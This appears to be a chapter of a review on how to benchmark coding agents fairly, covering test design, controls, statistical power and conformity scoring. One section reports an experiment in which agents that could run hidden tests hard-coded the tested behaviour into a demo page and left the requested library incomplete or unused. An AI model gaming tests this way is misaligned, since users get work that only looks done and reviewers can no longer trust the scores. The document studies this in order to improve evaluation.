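Agents can also inherit a record of what a client has already asked for. In *Take It from Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a partly finished project, a new request and the earlier conversation, which averaged 187 messages. They tested six combinations of model and harness on 37 requests from seven projects. Each result had to pass a build check, a target test for the new request and a regression check for earlier requirements that still applied.

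The figures are averages across the six combinations:

| What the agent received | Build | Target test | Regression | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 58.6% | 6.3% | 51.4% | 5.0% |
| Only the relevant messages | 47.3% | 3.2% | 40.5% | 2.7% |
| A correct list of the resulting requirements | 96.4% | 9.0% | 91.0% | 8.1% |

Models have difficulty finding the current requirements in a long conversation. In one project, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly noted requirements for eight mounting holes and a screw size on a circuit board. When the client later asked to move a battery connector, the model dropped those requirements as it updated its list. In a separate test of understanding, no model produced a completely correct list for any of the 312 requests.

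Supplying the correct list raised successful runs only from 11 to 18 out of 222. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to make the requested changes even when they know exactly what to do. They also take the high rates of successful builds and passed regression tests as a sign that agents could tell what should stay the same.

That second conclusion is doubtful. The starting projects already passed the build and regression checks and failed the target test, so an agent that submitted the project unchanged would presumably score 100% on both checks and 0% on the target test. Claude Sonnet 5 got exactly these scores with the correct list. It may have made changes that didn't work, or hardly any changes.

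The target tests may also be too strict. A test that fails on the starting project can detect missing work, but it may not accept every valid way of doing that work. A maintainer's review of the failed submissions would help to show whether the agents' work was inadequate or the tests rejected valid solutions. Until then, the 8.1% is better evidence that agents rarely pass these tests than that they can't take over a project.

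## How to compare agents fairly across the two settings

Maintainers can review a few hundred patches, but comparing the two settings requires far more submissions, so most have to be graded with tests. Equally good code should get the same test results in both settings. Researchers can check this by varying the surrounding code and the tests separately while holding everything else fixed.

### Four scores instead of two

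Suppose researchers choose a set of features and have an agent build each one twice, once inside the system it belongs to and once in an empty directory. They then grade every submission with behavioural tests and also with structural tests, which depend on internal names and organisation, as unit tests often do. This table uses invented resolved rates:

| | Structural tests | Behavioural tests | Effect of switching to behavioural tests |
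|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code present | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Surrounding code absent | 20% | 66% | +46 points |
| Effect of having the code | +40 points | +6 points | |

The surrounding code raises the score by 6 points under behavioural tests. It raises the score by 40 points under structural tests, mostly because the agent can read names it would otherwise have to guess. The 34-point difference is the interaction, which measures how much the apparent value of existing code depends on the choice of tests. Because the interaction is so large, the average effect of 23 points is far from the effect under either type of test.

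Suppose the researchers had filled only two of the cells, using structural tests with the code present and behavioural tests without it. They would have seen the agent score 60% with the code and 66% without it, and concluded that existing code makes the agent worse. In this example the code helps under both kinds of test, but switching from structural to behavioural tests adds 12 points, which outweighs the 6 points lost by removing the code.

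The 6-point difference in the behavioural column is the better estimate of the effect on ability, provided those tests make errors at the same rates in both rows. Even then, errors would shrink the measured difference. If the tests rejected 2% of correct submissions and accepted 20% of incorrect ones, the measured difference would be 78% of the true one, so the true effect would be nearly 8 points.

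Three earlier studies each filled part of the table:

| | Structural tests | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code present | Adnan and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Dente and colleagues |
| Surrounding code absent | Zhou and colleagues | Adnan and colleagues; Dente and colleagues |

Adnan and colleagues used a structural measure in one setting and a behavioural measure in the other, which is the misleading comparison in the invented example. (Their integration tests count as behavioural only if they really reached the new services.) Zhou and colleagues used structural measures in both settings, and Dente and colleagues used behavioural measures in both, but in each of these two studies the tasks also differed between the settings.

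Filling all four cells need not take much more work than filling two, because the agent runs only once in each setting and the graders run both sets of tests on each submission.

The design measures only the net effect of the surrounding code, which both informs and constrains the agent. A third row could help separate these two effects by having the agent start from an empty directory but follow the existing system's architecture, as in the strictest version of Dente and colleagues' experiment.

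### What to hold fixed

Every cell needs the same features, so researchers can only use features that make sense without an existing system, such as a payment service or a command-line tool. This excludes tasks like repairing one of Django's date widgets, which requires Django's existing code. The results would therefore apply to separable components and not to the bug fixes that make up most of SWE-bench.

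The agent should also receive the same requirements in the same way in both settings, because the way they are delivered can change the results. In FeatureLoop, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, 12 models attempted 61 tasks from the same starting repositories, with the same final requirements and checks. They completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came in steps, and 64.1% when they also received reports of what had failed. All 12 models did better in steps than all at once. The reason is uncertain, because working in steps gives an agent both more turns and a narrower focus. But an 11-point difference could easily hide the effect of the surrounding code.

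An existing repository usually still contains tests for the removed feature. An agent that can read them has a large advantage, as it did in FeatureBench, so researchers should also delete those tests from the agent's copy. If researchers want to provide worked examples, they can put the same ones in both prompts.

Some control submissions, which no agent under test has written, show whether the tests work at all:

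| Control | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A stub that starts but does nothing useful | Fails nearly everything | The tests don't reach the new code |
| The original human code | Passes everything | The environment or the tests are broken |
| An independent correct solution | Passes the behavioural tests | The tests require an arbitrary detail |
| A version with planted faults | Fails the relevant tests | The tests check too little |

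The stub sets a floor for the scores, and the two correct programs set a ceiling. The independent solution is the hardest to obtain because its author must not have seen the original code or the tests. For FeatureLoop, one author wrote the tests and another wrote the reference implementation, in separate workspaces, from the same description of the required behaviour. Each new test had to fail on the previous stage of the reference and pass on the new one. Human reviewers then checked trial runs by four coding models for signs of faulty tasks. This review is a useful safeguard because agents helped with the writing, so the two authors could still have misread the description in the same way.

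The tasks should be new or private, because testing a model on a project it remembers understates how much surrounding code helps on unfamiliar software. FeatureLoop ran its finished tests on later public versions of each repository and dropped any task whose complete feature already existed there. This removes tasks whose solutions appear in the project's own history, but not those whose solutions were published only elsewhere.

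### How many tasks and runs

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run that searched the directory solved the task.

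At the typical spread in that study, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 5-point one takes about two. The models tested were weaker than current ones, so the exact spread may differ now. The calculation also treats the 500 tasks as fixed. A different set of 500 could give a different result, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

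Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both sources of error. Suppose an agent truly resolves 50% of tasks in one setting and 60% in the other. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each setting has its own independent tasks and the agent tries each task once, the number needed per setting is

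n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term adds the variances of the two pass-or-fail scores, 0.25 and 0.24. The last term is the square of the difference to detect, so detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many tasks as detecting a 10-point difference.

Using the same tasks in both settings reduces the number, because an easy task tends to pass in both and a hard one to fail in both. Those tasks cancel out when the researchers subtract one score from the other. In the formula, pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two scores, which measures how closely they move together. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance falls from 0.49 to about 0.245, and the number of tasks halves:

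| Design | Variance | Different tasks needed | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one attempt each | 0.49 | 770 (385 per setting) | 770 |
| Same tasks in both settings, one attempt each | 0.245 | 193 | 386 |
| Same tasks in both settings, five attempts each | 0.085 | 67 | 670 |

The last row assumes that random variation between attempts at the same task adds 0.1 to the variance of each score, roughly as Bjarnason and colleagues' typical spread implies. Repeating attempts reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs, so it makes most sense when good tasks are scarce. By the same formula, a comparison with one paired attempt at each of 12 tasks, the number of services in the microservice study, could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points or more. The interaction is even harder to estimate because it is a difference between two differences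 and has the errors of both.

With one attempt per task, about a quarter of the paired tasks in this example would pass in one setting and fail in the other. Only these tasks show a difference between the settings, and Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, a standard method that analyses only such pairs.

Jarmak also warns that two tasks with the same name don't form a valid pair if their files differ, and dropped a planned pairing because one of the systems had received an altered repository. That experiment was meant to compare the two systems, so the altered files confounded the comparison. When researchers are studying the effect of surrounding code, the difference in files is what they are testing, so they can still pair the tasks if the libraries, tools, time limits and grading match.

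All these numbers are valid only if the tasks are independent, and tasks from one repository usually aren't. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the margin of error. A hundred tasks from 50 projects are therefore probably more informative than a hundred from four.

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. In one of Jarmak's own evaluations, one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, but by 0.0035 after three runs of each. If a study isn't precise enough to detect a difference that would change a decision, researchers should report the result as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the two settings are equal.

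### What each remedy gives up

Stating the interface in the task description keeps an agent from failing because of a name it couldn't have known. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark for building repositories from scratch, uses a contract that specifies package names, entry points, argument conventions, return types and required error types. But such a contract can leave the agent with less of the design to do.

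FeatureBench's experiment with hidden names was too small to show how much this inflates scores. A description should leave the most design work to the agent if it specifies only what users or other programs rely on, such as a service's web addresses and message fields.

A narrowly hard-coded solution can pass the same behavioural tests as a repository that others could maintain, so *ICAE-Bench* (2026) assesses design separately, including whether the agent kept the program's main logic apart from the code that connects it to the tests.

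Letting agents run the tests removes still more guesswork but can change what they build. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot CLI rebuild an interactive data table, written with the React framework, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The agents had the complete original code as their specification. The hidden tests checked 222 behaviours by operating a demonstration page in a browser, and the original passed all of them.

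The experiment had three conditions. In one, the agents had no access to the tests. In another, they could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but not its code, and the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. The last condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. Each of two models made three attempts under each condition:

| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Library parts missing or unused, Claude | Library parts missing or unused, GPT |
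|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Tests available, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161*, 221, 222 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Tests available, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

*In this attempt, the agent never ran the tests.

The right-hand columns come from inspecting four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, but when they had the tests, they often put the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. In eight cases the library had no working version of the inspected part, and in 12 it had one that the page never used. One GPT-5.5 attempt passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

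Ma and colleagues confirmed the inspection's findings by replacing parts of the libraries with code that does nothing, similar to the stub in the table of controls. After they disabled resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the tests had never depended on that library's resizing code. The same change to a Claude library that the page did use broke 12 of the 29 tests.

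This is strong evidence that access to the tests raised scores. All 11 attempts that ran the tests passed at least 221 of them, and none of the other seven passed more than 189. Some of the gap could come from the connecting code the researchers wrote by hand to test the libraries without a demonstration page, but probably not most of it. The experiment covers only one component and two models, so it is much weaker evidence about how often agents neglect what the user asked for, a question Ma and colleagues leave open.

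As an alternative to hiding the tests, the researchers could have supplied their own page that uses the library. The tests operated a page that the agent had written, so they never had to go through the library. With the researchers' page, a missing part would have caused failures. The agent would have needed to be told how that page calls the library, so behavioural tests often depend on a stated interface. To compare the two settings, it is probably safest to state the external interface in both prompts, keep the behavioural tests hidden and review the internal design separately.

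### Scoring behaviour and conformity separately

Tolerant tests seem to leave a real skill unmeasured. A developer who joins a project has to learn its conventions and write code that fits them, and an agent that ignores them leaves work for someone else. On this view, strict structural tests correctly fail such an agent.

But structural tests measure that skill badly, because they check for particular names, such as pylint's `get_annotation`, which no convention required. An agent could follow all of the project's conventions and still fail, or pass while breaking several. It's better to score each submission separately for behaviour and for conformity to the conventions.

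He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, did this for 121 tasks in six Python projects. They identified 160 norms, meaning requirements, recommendations and established conventions, from each project's documents, configuration, code and tests. About eight apply to the average task. Some concern contributions, such as adding tests or documentation, and others concern how the program behaves. These are the results without extra guidance:

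| Model | Tasks passing all functional tests | Contribution norms followed | Behavioural norms followed | Tasks passing all tests and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5% | 33.8% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 32.2% | 94.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.6% | 25.3% | 87.6% | 0.8% |

The last column shows why a single combined score would be a poor choice. Such a score makes all three models look almost useless, hides that one solves twice as many tasks as another, and counts a missing changelog entry the same as a crash. For example, one agent extended a feature of Jinja, a library for generating web pages, and passed all 171 functional checks. It also wrote tests and updated the documentation, but it left out the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires, which a maintainer could add in a minute.

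The two scores can also change independently. When Dang and colleagues gave agents a file with all of a project's rules, instead of a link to its documentation, average compliance rose by almost 9 percentage points. No agent's resolved rate changed by more than 2 points, so a benchmark that tested only functionality would not have shown the improvement.

Conformity scores should count only conventions that the project states or that an agent can find in its code. Reviewers can define a convention too broadly when they infer it from code. In Jinja, the functions that pick one item from a list, such as `first` and `max`, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. This convention doesn't cover every function that reduces a list to one value, since `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns empty text. He and colleagues therefore look for counterexamples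 before accepting a convention, and they don't count two functions as separate evidence if both rely on the same helper.

Some apparent conventions are requirements on behaviour. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before encoding them. When an agent added a new way to encode text in chunks, it left out this repair, but its code still passed all 18 functional checks. The new feature would fail on some users' text, so the repair should count towards the behavioural score, and the functional tests should have covered it.

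The checks for conformity need testing too. He and colleagues tested theirs on patches written to follow or break particular norms. The checks raised no false alarms and caught 302 of 341 violations. All 39 misses involved misleading documentation, because the checks detect whether the documentation changed but not whether the change is correct. Dang and colleagues' checks are less certain, since human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of 150.

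An empty directory has no conventions to discover, so researchers can compare conformity across the two settings only for rules they write into both prompts. For other conventions, they can use conformity scores only to compare agents within existing systems.

### Before comparing two published scores

Most readers won't run their own experiments, so they have to rely on what benchmark builders publish. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with its scores. The audit trail would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leakage into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

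The second score is probably the most useful item, because corrected tests can change the order of closely ranked agents. But a reader can't calculate it without knowing which tasks have faults, and OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for SWE-Bench Pro. A public list of hidden requirements could end up in training data and make the benchmark easier. Builders could reduce that risk by giving the details only to an outside auditor until they retire the tasks.

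Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how they were checked. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer model is better at programming in general or only at the tasks in that test.

Even without an audit trail, a reader can check several things:

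- Did both agents attempt the same tasks, starting from the same files?
- Do the tests use internal names, and if so, did the agents have them?
- Could either agent read or run the tests that graded it?
- Are both figures resolved rates, or is one a share of individual tests?
- How many attempts did each agent get, and in which harness?
- Could either model have seen the tasks or their solutions in training?

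An agent's score can change a lot depending on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, an agent resolved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, and 15.5% when all five had to. All three figures are accurate, but a company that can't easily check an agent's work might care most about the lowest.

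A small lead is weak evidence that one agent is better than another. If two agents resolve 78% and 80% of the same 500 tasks on one attempt each, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 3.6 points, assuming their results have a correlation of 0.5. If only the two totals are available, the results have to be treated as unrelated, and the margin rises to about 5 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

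Someone choosing an agent for a particular codebase may learn more from that codebase's past issues than from any leaderboard. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a way to use those issues without running tests. Software generates a list of criteria from each issue and the code before the fix, then scores patches against the list. On SWE-bench Verified, the method ranked 15 systems in nearly the same order as their resolved rates, even though it scored only patches that had failed the tests. That is encouraging for broad rankings, but the resolved rates themselves depend on flawed tests, and the scores varied when the software regenerated the criteria, so a buyer would still want to run the most promising agents' code.
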